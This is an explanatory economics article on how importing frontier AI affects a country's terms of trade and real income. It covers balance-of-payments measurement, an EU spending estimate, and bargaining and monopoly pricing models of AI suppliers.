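# Terms of trade for countries that import frontier AI

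## What are terms of trade, and how does imported AI change them?

A country's terms of trade are the ratio of its export prices to its import prices. When the ratio rises, the country can buy more imports with the same quantity of exports. Economists have mostly used the measure to study countries that sell copper or coffee and buy machinery or oil.

Frontier AI (the most capable general AI models available at a given time) gives many more countries a reason to watch their terms of trade. A few firms, mainly American and Chinese, make these models. Most other countries are AI-importing countries, meaning their firms and households get frontier AI mainly from foreign suppliers. These countries pay for the AI itself, but AI also changes the prices of many other traded goods and services, including the accounting, software and customer support that some of them export.

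Terms of trade differ from the trade balance, which is the value of exports minus the value of imports. A country can run a growing surplus while its terms of trade worsen, if it sells enough extra volume at falling prices. Terms of trade also differ from the exchange rate. A weaker currency raises the home-currency price of imports and usually of exports as well, so the ratio between them may hardly move. But it does change the price of traded things relative to things sold only at home, such as haircuts and rents. Kohli (2023) counts this as a separate "real-exchange-rate effect" on a country's income and notes that nearly all national statistical agencies leave it out.

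The phrase also doesn't refer to the conditions in a contract. An AI supplier may reserve the right to withdraw a model, and a foreign government may restrict who can use it. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), about 90% of the computing capacity behind frontier AI is under American or Chinese control, and no other country has a model among the fifty ranked highest. Other countries' access therefore depends on the commercial decisions of foreign companies and the rules of foreign governments. Losing that access could do great damage without changing the terms of trade, because a price index leaves out anything a country can't buy.

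### Why real income can part from GDP

Real GDP measures what a country produces, at constant prices, while real income measures what the proceeds will buy. Trade makes the two differ because, as Reinsdorf (2009) explains in *Terms of Trade Effects*, a trading country consumes a different mix of things from the mix it produces. The income measure is called real gross domestic income (real GDI), or command-basis GDP in US statistics, and the gap between it and real GDP is the "trading gain". The official US definition, BEA's *Command-basis gross domestic product*, deflates both exports and imports by the prices of what residents buy.

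South Korea, a large seller of memory chips, shows how much faster real GDI can grow than real GDP. In the third quarter of 2026 its real GDP grew 1.0% on the previous quarter and its real GDI 3.4%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026). Real GDP was up 3.4% on a year earlier. Real GDI was up 18.8%, its fastest growth in nearly 49 years, because demand from AI data centres had sharply raised chip prices. Yet Park (2026) reports in *Real household income falls despite chip export boom* that average household income fell 2.1% after inflation in that quarter. A national gain from trade prices goes first to the owners of exporting firms, and Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and the global economy* that five firms earned 43% of South Korea's export revenue in early 2026.

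National income is domestic income minus the net income that residents pay to foreigners. The South African Reserve Bank's *Methodological challenges in measuring gross national income* shows the steps for South Africa in 2018, when the trading gain was about 1.6% of real GDP. The subtraction matters for AI when a foreign supplier earns money through a local subsidiary and takes it home as profit, because import prices don't include that money.

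To a first approximation, the effect of trade prices on real income follows a short rule:

$$\text{change in real income (\% of GDP)} = s_X \times \%\Delta P_X - s_M \times \%\Delta P_M$$

Here $s_X$ and $s_M$ are exports and imports as shares of GDP, and $P_X$ and $P_M$ are their average prices. Reinsdorf derives the formula by holding quantities at their starting levels and measuring both prices relative to domestic prices. If trade is balanced, the two shares are equal, the domestic price level cancels out, and only the terms of trade matter. With exports and imports each at 10% of GDP, a 10% improvement in the terms of trade is worth about 1% of GDP.

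The effects are usually small, with a median of 0.2 percentage points of growth in annual US data. But the oil shocks of late 1973 and 1980 each took more than a point off real GDI growth. In the first half of 2008, higher prices for oil and other commodities took 2 points off real GDI growth at an annual rate, so real GDI shrank while real GDP was still growing.

Firms buy most AI as an input, as they do oil. *GDP is a measure of output, not welfare* (Oulton, 2019) describes a country that makes one good and imports an input for it. When the input gets cheaper, firms use more of it and produce more, until the last unit adds only as much output as it costs. Real GDP subtracts imported inputs, so the extra output and the extra input cancel, and GDP doesn't change. Consumption still rises, because the country gives up less of its output for each unit it imports. A fall in the price of imported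 AI can therefore make a country richer without immediately raising its real GDP.

The result assumes fixed supplies of labour and capital. Oulton notes that when the import is a capital good, such as AI servers, cheaper imports speed up investment and GDP does rise. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, relaxes the labour assumption in a model of a country that imports AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and so can replace purchased or in-house work. With trade balanced and export prices fixed, the change in residents' real consumption equals the change in value added at constant prices, minus the quantity of agents imported times the change in their price. Value added is output less purchased inputs, which pays domestic wages and profits. In his model, value added can fall because some of the workers whom agents replace end up with no paid hours.

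### Three prices, and a worked example

Imported AI affects a country's terms of trade through the price of AI, the prices of foreign goods and services made with AI, and the prices of the country's own exports.

The price of using AI of a given quality has mostly fallen so far, by about 80% over two years according to an estimate cited in *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026). Suppliers may still be able to charge more once their customers have lost the staff who used to do the work. Meanwhile, Aldasoro and colleagues find that countries building data centres have paid more for chips and servers. Their *Online annex* shows that terms of trade weakened more between late 2023 and late 2025 in economies with better digital infrastructure, but this is a correlation across 21 countries, so it is suggestive at most.

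Foreign firms that adopt AI can produce more cheaply, and competition pushes them to pass on some of the saving. An AI-importing country then pays less for foreign software, finance or professional services, even if its own firms don't use AI. But the same competition lowers the world price of any of these that the country exports, so Filippucci and colleagues call the net effect on its terms of trade ambiguous. They also note that countries tend to export a few things and import many, so AI's effect on export prices varies much more between countries than its effect on import prices.

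Suppose a country's exports equal 30% of its GDP, and a third of those exports are office services such as bookkeeping and call centres. Its imports also equal 30% of GDP, including AI worth 1% of GDP. The price of office services falls 20%, the price of AI rises 50%, and other import prices fall 3%. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that quantities stay fixed.

| | Share of GDP | Price change | Effect on real income (% of GDP) |
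|---|---|---|---|
| Office services exported | 10 | −20% | −2.00 |
| Other exports | 20 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Other imports | 29 | −3% | +0.87 |
| Imported AI | 1 | +50% | −0.50 |
| Total | | | −1.63 |

Export prices have fallen 6.7% on average and import prices 1.2%, so the terms of trade have worsened by about 5.5%. The country has lost purchasing power equal to about 1.6% of GDP.

For a country with these exports, changes in the price of bookkeeping matter far more than changes in the price of the AI that does it. Even if AI were free, the country would save one point of GDP and still come out slightly behind. To break even at the higher AI price, it would need other import prices to fall by 8.6% rather than 3%.

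Holding quantities fixed somewhat overstates the loss, because over time the country can move workers out of office services and use less AI when its price rises. The 1.6% figure also leaves out anything AI adds to the country's own output, which is counted in GDP.

### What a price ratio misses

A new product has no earlier price to compare with, so the import price index leaves out the gain from its arrival. Measured terms of trade therefore understate what importers have gained. This is a serious problem for AI, because much of its benefit comes from tasks that no imported product could do before.

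Robert Feenstra proposed a correction in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices* (1994). If nothing has disappeared from the market, his method multiplies the ordinary import price index by

$$\lambda^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of current import spending that goes to products that already existed, and $\sigma$ measures how readily buyers switch between products. The harder a new product is to replace, the more its arrival is worth. Christian Broda and David Weinstein applied the approach to American imports in *Globalization and the Gains from Variety* (2006) and put the gain from new varieties between 1972 and 2001 at 2.6% of GDP.

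Suppose AI were a new import for the country in the example and took up one thirtieth of its import spending. With $\sigma$ at 3, the corrected import price index would be 1.7% lower than the published one, a gain of about 0.5% of GDP. With $\sigma$ at 2, the gain would double. These figures give only a sense of scale, because the formula assumes that AI competes with other imports, while in practice it often competes with domestic staff.

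A country's welfare can also rise while its terms of trade worsen, if its own productivity gains lowered its export prices. Filippucci and colleagues find this in their model for countries that adopt AI heavily. If office-service firms in the country from the earlier example produce 25% more with the same staff, selling that output at a 20% lower price brings in the same revenue as before. The loss of 2.0% of GDP disappears and the country ends up 0.37% better off, although its terms of trade still worsen by 5.5%.

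### When growth leaves a country poorer

That outcome depends on foreigners buying 25% more office services when the price falls by 20%. If the price has to fall by 30% before they buy that much, revenue from office services drops from 10% of GDP to 8.75%, so the country earns less than it did before its firms became more productive.

Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, worked out when this happens. He assumed two countries, two goods, full employment and growth in only one of the countries. Growth makes that country worse off if

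$$\frac{C}{M}\,e_d+\frac{Y}{M}\,e_s+g<1-e_f$$

$C$ is the country's consumption of the kind of good it imports, $Y$ is its own production of that good, and $M$ is the amount it imports. The elasticities $e_d$ and $e_s$ measure how strongly home buyers cut back and home producers expand, respectively, when the good's price rises. The term $g$ is the part of each unit of growth that goes into producing the good at home, and $e_f$ is the elasticity of foreign demand for the country's exports.

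If import prices rise just enough to cancel the whole gain from growth, the left side is how much the country's demand for imports falls, and the right side is how much the foreign supply of them falls. If supply falls more than demand, import prices have to rise further, and the country ends up poorer than it was before the growth.

Since $e_d$ and $e_s$ are positive, this requires either inelastic foreign demand ($e_f$ below 1) or growth that draws resources out of import-competing production ($g$ below zero). Neither is enough unless the left side is also small, as it is when the country makes little of what it imports and its buyers have few substitutes. If the country makes none of what it imports, $e_d$ is 0.2, and all its growth is in exports, the elasticity of foreign demand would have to be below 0.8.

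Few AI-importing countries sell enough of any service to move its world price alone, so their own adoption of AI is unlikely to impoverish them in Bhagwati's sense. Adoption by many countries at once is more likely to hurt them, because it can lower the world price. A small country that doesn't adopt AI still faces the lower price, without a productivity gain to offset it.

The Prebisch-Singer thesis, which Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer put forward separately in 1950, holds that the prices of primary commodities fall over the long run relative to the prices of manufactures, so countries that export commodities and import manufactures keep losing purchasing power. One reason is that people spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials as they get richer. Another is that commodity producers face many competitors and so pass their productivity gains on to buyers as lower prices,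 while industrial firms and their organised workers keep more of theirs as profits and wages. Later studies of long price series have found a modest downward trend in some periods and none in others, and Oulton writes of "allegedly declining" terms of trade. The argument about competition applies fairly directly to a country that sells office services in a crowded market and buys AI from a handful of firms. The 80% fall in the quality-adjusted cost of AI is evidence against it, since these firms have so far passed large productivity gains on to buyers.

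## How do countries buy foreign AI, and how much do they pay for it?

How much AI prices matter to a country depends on how much AI it buys, and that amount is hard to find. The balance of payments, which records a country's transactions with the rest of the world, has no separate line for AI. Payments for AI are recorded under different headings, or not at all, depending on how customers buy it.

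| How the customer buys | Who gets the money, and where | Does the payment recur? | Entry in the balance of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscription | AI company, in the US or a billing hub such as Ireland | Every month | Computer services |
| Metered use through a programming interface | AI company, in the US or a billing hub | With every use | Computer services |
| AI inside office software | Software company, in the US or a billing hub | Every month or year | Computer services, mixed with the rest of the bundle |
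| Cloud contract | Cloud company, which passes most of it to the AI company | With every use | Computer services, mixed with storage and computing |
| Foreign-run data centre in the country | Operator's local subsidiary | With every use | None for the sale; investment income for the owner's profit |
| Imported chips and servers | Hardware sellers, largely in Asia | When equipment needs replacing | Goods |
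| Downloaded open-weight model | Nobody for the model; whoever supplies the computers, at home or abroad | Hosting costs recur | None for the model |

A subscription is an access fee, a fixed charge for permission to use AI. By January 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had plans at $8, $20 and $200 a month. It launched the $8 plan in 171 countries before the United States, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*.

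Businesses that run AI agents or build AI into their own products mostly pay usage fees, usually charged per token, a piece of text a little shorter than the average word. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a market researcher's profile of the American company behind the Claude models, lists one of them, Opus 5.5, at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, an agent that reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 while fixing a piece of software would cost $24, before any discount for rereading the same text. One such job every working day comes to about $5,300 a year, against $240 for a basic subscription. That difference explains why usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions only 21%.

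Some AI arrives inside products that people already pay for. Google can build its Gemini models into its office software and send the customer one bill. If the price of the bundle rises, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase reflects a better product rather than a higher price, and their choice affects measured terms of trade. Professional services can also include AI. The consulting firm PwC packages Claude into work for its clients, so a company that hires consultants abroad may import AI without dealing with an AI supplier.

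Many companies buy AI through the cloud provider that already hosts their data, such as Amazon or Google, which keeps a commission and passes the rest to the AI developer. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through these two firms in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, and that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Statisticians can't distinguish these purchases from other cloud spending by looking at the invoices.

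Countries can also buy AI from foreign-run data centres within their borders. American cloud companies control 35% of Europe's computing capacity and 70% of its cloud market, according to Allianz Trade's *AI is rewiring global trade* (2026). If a German firm buys AI from one of these companies' German subsidiaries, the sale isn't an import, because both parties are resident in Germany. Money still leaves the country when the subsidiary buys servers abroad, pays its parent for technology or earns a profit for it, while wages, electricity payments and local taxes stay in Germany.

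A company can also buy its own chips and servers, which is a single import of goods until the equipment wears out or becomes outdated. It might then run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use on their own or rented computers. The Chinese company Moonshot released such a model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. A European firm that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines pays Moonshot nothing. If the firm instead rents access to the model from Fireworks, an American hosting company, the balance of payments records an import of computer services from the United States and nothing from China.

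### Where the money disappears from view

The balance of payments classifies a sale by the seller's country of residence, regardless of who owns the seller. This matters for AI because American technology companies bill much of the world through subsidiaries in low-tax countries, especially Ireland.

Suppose a French company pays €100 for AI to the Irish subsidiary of an American supplier. The subsidiary spends €10 on staff and offices in Ireland, pays its parent €70 for the right to sell the model and has €20 left as profit. France records a €100 import of computer services from Ireland and no payment to the United States. Ireland records a €100 export, a €70 payment for the use of American intellectual property, and €20 of investment income for the American parent, even if the subsidiary keeps the money in Ireland.

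For the euro area, the purchase counts as a €70 import and a €20 income payment. If the group cut its internal charge to €40, the area's recorded imports would fall by €30 and its income payments would rise by €30, but the French company would still pay €100. An import price index could therefore change even when the price customers pay does not.

The real figures follow this pattern. Allianz Trade reports that Ireland exported $173bn of information and communication services in 2024, more than the rest of the EU ($142bn) or the United States ($108bn). The rest of the EU had a $45bn deficit in these services, mostly with Ireland. Banque de France (2026) puts Ireland's imports of American intellectual property at €141bn in 2024, which includes payments for pharmaceutical patents as well as software.

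These sums don't measure spending on AI. The Irish figure was already very large when there was very little AI to sell. Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $386m in 2024, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and Sacra's *OpenAI* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) at $6bn.

Central-bank economists Emter, Fidora and colleagues (2026), in *The narrowing of the euro area current account balance in 2025*, consider it likely that AI adoption raised the euro area's services imports that year. Their evidence is that the area's deficits with the United States grew in charges for intellectual property and in "other business services", which would happen if customers were paying more for digital services that use AI. They give no separate figure for AI. They also estimate that American multinationals account for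 almost 90% of the euro area's services deficit with the United States, so changes in those firms' internal payments could produce the same pattern.

The euro area's services surplus fell from 1.2% of GDP in 2024 to 0.9% in 2025, a drop of nearly €50bn. The size of the drop suggests that payments for AI models were a small part of it. Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2025 was $4.6bn, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $20bn. Even if all their customers had been in the euro area, their payments would have accounted for less than half the drop. Firms' spending on cloud computing and software to use AI could account for more, but the statistics don't report it separately from other spending on cloud computing and software.

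Only about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users pay for it, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. Free use benefits an importing country but doesn't appear in its import bill or import prices. OpenAI has added advertising to its free tier, which will bring part of the cost into the trade statistics. For example, a French retailer that advertises to French users of ChatGPT will be importing a business service, and its customers may end up paying for it through higher shop prices.

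Filippucci and colleagues adjust their model of AI and trade for under-reported services trade. The adjustment raises the estimated gains from foreign AI only moderately, and only in a few countries, which gives some reassurance about estimates of AI's benefits. It is less helpful for estimating how much countries pay for foreign AI, which will remain guesswork until suppliers or statistical offices publish sales by country.

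### Who uses AI and who pays for it

Most users of American AI live abroad, but they provide a much smaller share of the revenue. Almost 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, and India, Brazil, Japan and France are among its largest markets. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from abroad (Malay Mail, 2025). But only about a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026).

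Most of the gap probably exists because businesses, rather than consumers, bring in most of the money, and American businesses have been quick to adopt AI. Prices also differ between countries. OpenAI, for example, sells a plan for about $5 a month in countries such as India. But the one-third figure may be too low. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and some of its customers are software companies that put Claude into their own products. If an American software company buys Claude and sells the resulting product to a Japanese bank, Anthropic's sale is American even though Japan has imported AI.

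Some smaller economies also use AI heavily. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* finds that the United States and India have the most ChatGPT users, while Singapore and the Netherlands are among the countries where the largest share of people use it. Among more than 70 countries, the highest-ranked use three times as much of the models' reasoning per person as the lowest-ranked. Claude use per person is higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in the United States.

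In the best-known estimate of what one group of importers pays, Allianz Trade puts the euro area's spending on American chatbot subscriptions at €2.7bn a year, with about 3% of people subscribing. The figure is plausible, because 3% of the area's 350 million people paying €20 a month would spend €2.5bn a year. A check based on OpenAI's users gives a similar answer. OpenAI declared 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Searchlab (2026), and if 5% of them paid €20 a month, OpenAI alone would collect €1.9bn a year.

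Allianz Trade expects the payments to reach €34bn if half the population subscribed. Scaling today's €2.7bn from 3% of the population to 50% would give €45bn, so the higher scenario must assume a lower average payment or a smaller pool of possible subscribers. Allianz Trade describes the €34bn as 20% of the "current EU–US goods services deficit", which implies a deficit of €170bn. This must mean the services deficit, because Europe sells more goods to the United States than it buys. Today's payments are less than 2% of that deficit.

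These estimates cover only subscriptions. They leave out usage fees, which bring Anthropic almost four times as much as subscriptions do, as well as AI inside software bundles and the hardware that AI runs on. If every supplier had Anthropic's mix of revenue, €2.7bn of subscriptions would mean a total bill of about €13bn, or 0.08% of the euro area's GDP.

### An estimate for the European Union

Another way to estimate total spending on foreign AI is to start from the suppliers' revenue. Sacra puts annualised revenue at $80bn for Anthropic, as of the end of October 2026, and at $50bn for OpenAI. The central case below assumes that each company earns a third of its revenue outside the United States, as Anthropic did in 2025.

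The estimate then assumes that two fifths of this foreign revenue comes from the EU. The EU has roughly a fifth of ChatGPT's users outside North America, and the estimate doubles that share because European customers are more likely to buy paid plans and business services than users in India or Brazil. It adds 50% for other foreign suppliers, such as Google and Microsoft, and uses an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

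For comparison, the EU imported €922bn of goods and services from the rest of the world in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Eurostat figures reproduced by Kurzy.cz. Multiplied by four, that is €3.7tn a year, compared with the annual GDP of about €19tn implied by the same table.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, annualised revenue | $130bn | $130bn | $130bn |
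| Share earned outside the US | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| EU's share of that | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Added for other foreign suppliers | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| EU's annual AI bill | €12bn | €23bn | €57bn |
| Share of EU GDP | 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.30% |
| Share of EU imports | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

The EU's share of foreign revenue and the allowance for other suppliers are the weakest numbers here because neither is based on published sales. The revenue figures also aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies, including their commission, and OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The estimate covers what European customers pay, which is more than the balance of payments will show as imports, because some of the AI comes from American-owned data centres inside the EU. It excludes chips and servers.

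Under the central assumptions, a doubling of AI prices would reduce the EU's real income by 0.12% of GDP and worsen its terms of trade by about 0.6%. The income loss is smaller than the 0.2-point effect that Reinsdorf found for trade prices in a typical year in the United States. In the high case, the loss would be 0.3% of GDP, large enough for economists to notice. For now, AI models are too small a part of most countries' imports for their price to move the terms of trade much.

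Hardware is a larger expense. Emter and colleagues find that the euro area's deficit in goods for AI data centres was almost 0.3% of GDP in 2025, and that these goods made up about 13% of its goods imports.

Poorer countries may pay a similar share of their income for foreign AI, even at lower prices. A $5 monthly plan costs $60 a year, and India's GDP per head is a little under $3,000. If one Indian in twenty subscribed, payments would total about 0.1% of GDP.

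The bill is also growing very fast. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue was $29bn at the end of 2025 and has risen about 4.5 times in less than a year. Customers are using far more AI, even as prices have fallen. Anthropic estimates that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters of 2026. A rising AI bill therefore doesn't mean that an importer's terms of trade are getting worse.

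A larger bill makes a country more sensitive to future price changes. The EU's bill would have to grow about eightfold to reach 1% of GDP, the level in the earlier worked example. That would take less than a year and a half at this year's pace, or about three years if growth slowed to a doubling every year. Growth is already slowing, with Anthropic's quarterly revenue rising 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third.

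## Who sets the price of imported AI, and who keeps the savings?

A growing AI bill is good news for the country that pays it if the AI saves more than it costs. When a Brazilian accounting firm hands its bookkeeping to a foreign AI agent, the work costs less than before, and the price of the agent determines how the firm and the supplier divide the difference. Levy Yeyati uses a simple rule for that price:

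$$P=\zeta\,C+(1-\zeta)\,c$$

Here $C$ is the cost of doing the task with domestic labour, $c$ is the supplier's own cost, and $\zeta$ (zeta) is the fraction of the cost saving that the supplier captures, from 0 to 1. Suppose a task costs 100 with domestic labour and costs the supplier 10, leaving a saving of 90 to divide. If the supplier's share is 0.1, the supplier charges 19 and the buyer keeps 81. If the share is 0.8, the supplier charges 82 and the buyer keeps 18.

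The rule comes from a standard model of bargaining. If the two sides fail to agree, the buyer pays domestic workers to do the task and the supplier sells nothing. A deal at price $P$ therefore gains the buyer $C-P$ and the supplier $P-c$, and the two settle on the price that maximises

$$(P-c)^{\zeta}\,(C-P)^{1-\zeta}$$

The solution splits the saving in the proportions $\zeta$ and $1-\zeta$. A supplier with a small share can still earn a large profit margin. For example, a supplier with a share of 0.1 sells at nearly twice its cost.

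When technology improves, the supplier's share determines how much of the cost saving reaches the importing country. If the supplier's cost halves from 10 to 5, the price falls from 19 to 14.5 at a share of 0.1, but only from 82 to 81 at a share of 0.8. At the higher share, cheaper computing barely improves the country's terms of trade.

The price also depends on local wages. Where the same task costs 30 with domestic labour, a supplier that takes 0.8 of the saving charges 26. It can therefore charge a poor country much less than a rich one and still take the same fraction of the saving.

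Levy Yeyati assumes that competition keeps any buyer from paying more than a rival supplier's price plus the cost of switching to it. If a rival charges 20 and switching costs 10, a supplier that wanted to charge 82 can charge at most 30, and its share of the saving falls from 80% to 22%. He doesn't estimate the share for any country, because that would require data on suppliers' costs or on the bargaining. Instead, he calculates results for shares from 0 to 98%.

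### One foreign supplier with two kinds of fee

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model the extreme case of a single supplier with no rivals, selling to a country that imports all its AI. The country has two sectors, and both sell only at home. In one, which could be professional services, many firms sell slightly different products, and new firms enter until profits are zero. The other covers the rest of the economy and doesn't use AI. Households spend a fixed share of their income on each.

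Professional services firms use skilled and unskilled labour to produce each unit of output. If they adopt AI, they still need skilled labour, but AI replaces all the unskilled labour. The unskilled workers then have to find jobs in the rest of the economy, which pushes down their wages.

The supplier charges a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee to each firm. The usage fee raises the cost of every unit firms produce, which raises their prices. The access fee adds to the fixed cost each firm must recover, so the market supports fewer firms and customers have less to choose from. Both fees go abroad, and the firms that pay them do not consider the income the rest of the country loses.

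The limit on the fees is the adoption frontier, the set of highest fees at which every firm still prefers to use AI. A firm that turns AI down saves the access fee. It can also hire the workers whom its competitors have let go, at their new, lower wages. The usage fee $p$ can therefore be at most

$$p=m\left(\frac{F}{F+\phi}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}-s$$

where $m$ is the unit cost of a firm that stays with human workers, $s$ is the skilled labour that an AI-using firm still needs per unit, $F$ is a firm's other fixed costs, $\phi$ is the access fee, and $\sigma$ measures how readily customers switch between firms. A higher access fee leaves room for only a lower usage fee. The workers' wages enter through $m$, so the cheaper displaced workers become, the less the supplier can charge.

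Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically uses both fees and pushes them to the frontier. A numerical example shows why a regulator can't regulate one fee at a time. Suppose households spend half their income on professional services, $\sigma$ is 3, and a unit of services costs 100 without AI. With AI, a unit costs 20 in skilled labour plus the usage fee. For simplicity, assume also that wages stay the same when workers change sector, that AI costs the supplier nothing to run, and that the country pays its AI bill with goods from the rest of the economy. The paper's equations then give the following results.

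| Rule for the supplier | Usage fee | Access fee (multiple of a firm's other fixed costs) | Number of firms (100 without AI) | Supplier's revenue (% of the country's wages) | Change in residents' real income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 | 1.2 | 41 | 35% | −12% |
| Usage fee capped at 30 | 30 | 3.0 | 22 | 34% | −16% |
| Access fee banned | 80 | 0 | 100 | 32% | 0% |
| Usage fee capped at 30, access fee banned | 30 | 0 | 100 | 24% | +41% |

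With no limits on the supplier's fees, AI cuts the unit cost of professional services by a third, but residents end up 12% poorer and more than half the firms close. A cap on the usage fee makes things worse, because the supplier raises the access fee and keeps nearly all its revenue. If the access fee is banned, the supplier raises the usage fee until a unit costs 100 again, which leaves the country exactly where it was before AI. This outcome matches a supplier's share of 1 in Levy Yeyati's rule. Residents keep part of the saving only when both fees are limited.

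These effects are far too large to be a forecast, because the model assumes that half of all spending goes to an industry in which AI has replaced most of the labour. The 12% loss also depends on the assumption that firms' other fixed costs are licence fees, which the government returns to households, so households lose some income whenever a firm closes. If those costs were rent paid to foreigners, the access fee would do less harm.

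### When dearer AI hurts the workers it replaced

Athey and Scott Morton describe a "double harm" to unskilled workers. These workers first lose real income when cheap AI arrives and pushes them into other jobs, and they lose again if the supplier then raises its price. In most economic models, by contrast, people who lose their jobs to a machine benefit when it becomes more expensive, because some employers go back to hiring.

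The second loss occurs because adoption is all-or-nothing. As long as the fees stay below the frontier, no firm rehires when the price rises, so the displaced workers recover none of their losses. They also pay more for professional services and have fewer firms to choose from.

However, more expensive AI also shrinks professional services, and the skilled workers who leave the industry can make unskilled workers elsewhere more productive and raise their money wages. If skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other, this wage effect disappears and both groups lose in real terms, but if employers need them in fixed proportions, unskilled workers may gain.

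These results depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the country can't export what AI helps it produce. In a simpler version of the model, both sectors sell abroad at fixed world prices. A fall in the price of AI then always raises national income by the amount of AI imported times the fall in price, as in the earlier rule for trade prices. Double harm to one group of workers is still possible in that version.

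Athey and Scott Morton leave exports out of their main model, arguing that worldwide adoption may push down the prices of the services that countries hoped to sell. The model therefore doesn't explain how the country earns the money for its AI, which is the question Levy Yeyati's model starts from.

The other assumption is that there is only one supplier. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that open models, new competitors and fast followers might keep prices down.

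### Tucker's objection

In *Monetizing AI* (2025), a Technology Policy Institute podcast interview, MIT economist Catherine Tucker explained the argument of her *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025). She had written it for a conference on transformative AI, where economists feared a "double whammy" in which workers lose their jobs and a monopolist's prices then take away what they would have gained as consumers. Tucker replied that the harm depends on how suppliers charge, which economists have been bad at predicting.

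Tucker's example is the web browser of the late 1990s. Browsers had a menu of "channels", and people worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney heavily for a good place on it. Those fixed costs would have driven out smaller producers, much as the access fee does in Athey and Scott Morton's model. The channels disappeared within a few years, advertising paid for most of the web, and publishing online became easier. Tucker thinks advertising has more mixed effects on consumers than a subscription whose price a monopolist can raise.

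Part of Tucker's objection doesn't apply to Athey and Scott Morton's model. Tucker takes the fear to be about rising monthly subscription prices, but they model sales to businesses, which bring in most of the AI suppliers' revenue. Tucker also considers sales to businesses, and says the result then depends on how competitive the suppliers and their business customers are.

Tucker's point is stronger against the access fee. Subscriptions at $20 or $200 a month are tiny compared with the cost of setting up a firm, and firms usually pay them per employee, so the fee grows with the firm. Suppliers today don't charge anything like an access fee that could close half an industry. Suppliers that can't use such a fee have to rely on usage fees, which brings the real market closer to the third row of the table than to the first. Tucker also observed that suppliers were charging by the query simply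 because they incur their own costs by the query. If so, the present mix of fees reflects habit as much as strategy, and it could change.

### What a supplier with a conscience would charge

A monopolist could also choose to charge less than the profit-maximizing price. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they aim to benefit humanity as well as their shareholders, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) calculates the prices this aim would imply. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

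They start from Lerner's rule, which says that a profit-maximising monopolist sets

$$\frac{P-c}{P}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%. For a supplier with social aims, they replace the 1 on the right with a number that reflects those aims. Concern for customers' access to AI makes the number smaller and the price lower. Concern about disrupting people's jobs makes it larger. Concern about inequality can move it either way, depending on whether AI competes with poor workers or rich ones.

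They apply the formula to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI can do each job at half the cost of a worker. A supplier that only maximises profit charges 32% above its cost at first. Its markup rises to 50% in the long run because workers leave the occupation at 4% a year and stop competing with the AI. A supplier that would give up a dollar of profit to create two dollars of value for society charges 15% above cost at first and 20% later.

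AI costs half as much as a worker here, so the markup equals the share of the original saving that the supplier takes. That share rises from 0.32 to 0.5 for the profit-maximising supplier and from 0.15 to 0.2 for the other.

A supplier that also wants to avoid disrupting the labour market charges more at first, especially for AI that replaces low-paid workers. With this added aim, the initial markup on such AI is 33%, about what a profit-maximiser would charge. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a dominant supplier does the most good by not using its market power, except perhaps in the very short run.

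In their model, high AI prices protect workers, which is the opposite of the double harm, because AI and people supply the same skill at the same price, so any rise in the price of AI raises wages in that occupation. The disagreement with Athey and Scott Morton is about whether employers would hire people again if AI became somewhat more expensive. Employers seem more likely to do so in the first years of adoption, while the workers and the routines for managing them are still there.

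Lehr and Restrepo also model a single economy that includes both the supplier's owners and its customers. A supplier might care less about customers abroad, and an importing country has no way to make it care. Competition between suppliers protects importers more dependably. In an extension with several suppliers, the formula for two profit-maximising firms with equal costs gives the same 15% and 20% as the one for the socially minded monopolist. With five firms, the long-run markup is about 7%.

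### How much market power do suppliers have?

AI prices over the past few years don't look like a monopolist's. Levy Yeyati cites *Stanford AI Index* figures showing that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Domestic wages barely changed in that time. Under the bargaining rule, the price can never fall below the supplier's share multiplied by the domestic cost of the work. Since the price fell almost 300-fold while that cost barely changed, the supplier's share can't be large, at least for work that GPT-3.5 could do.

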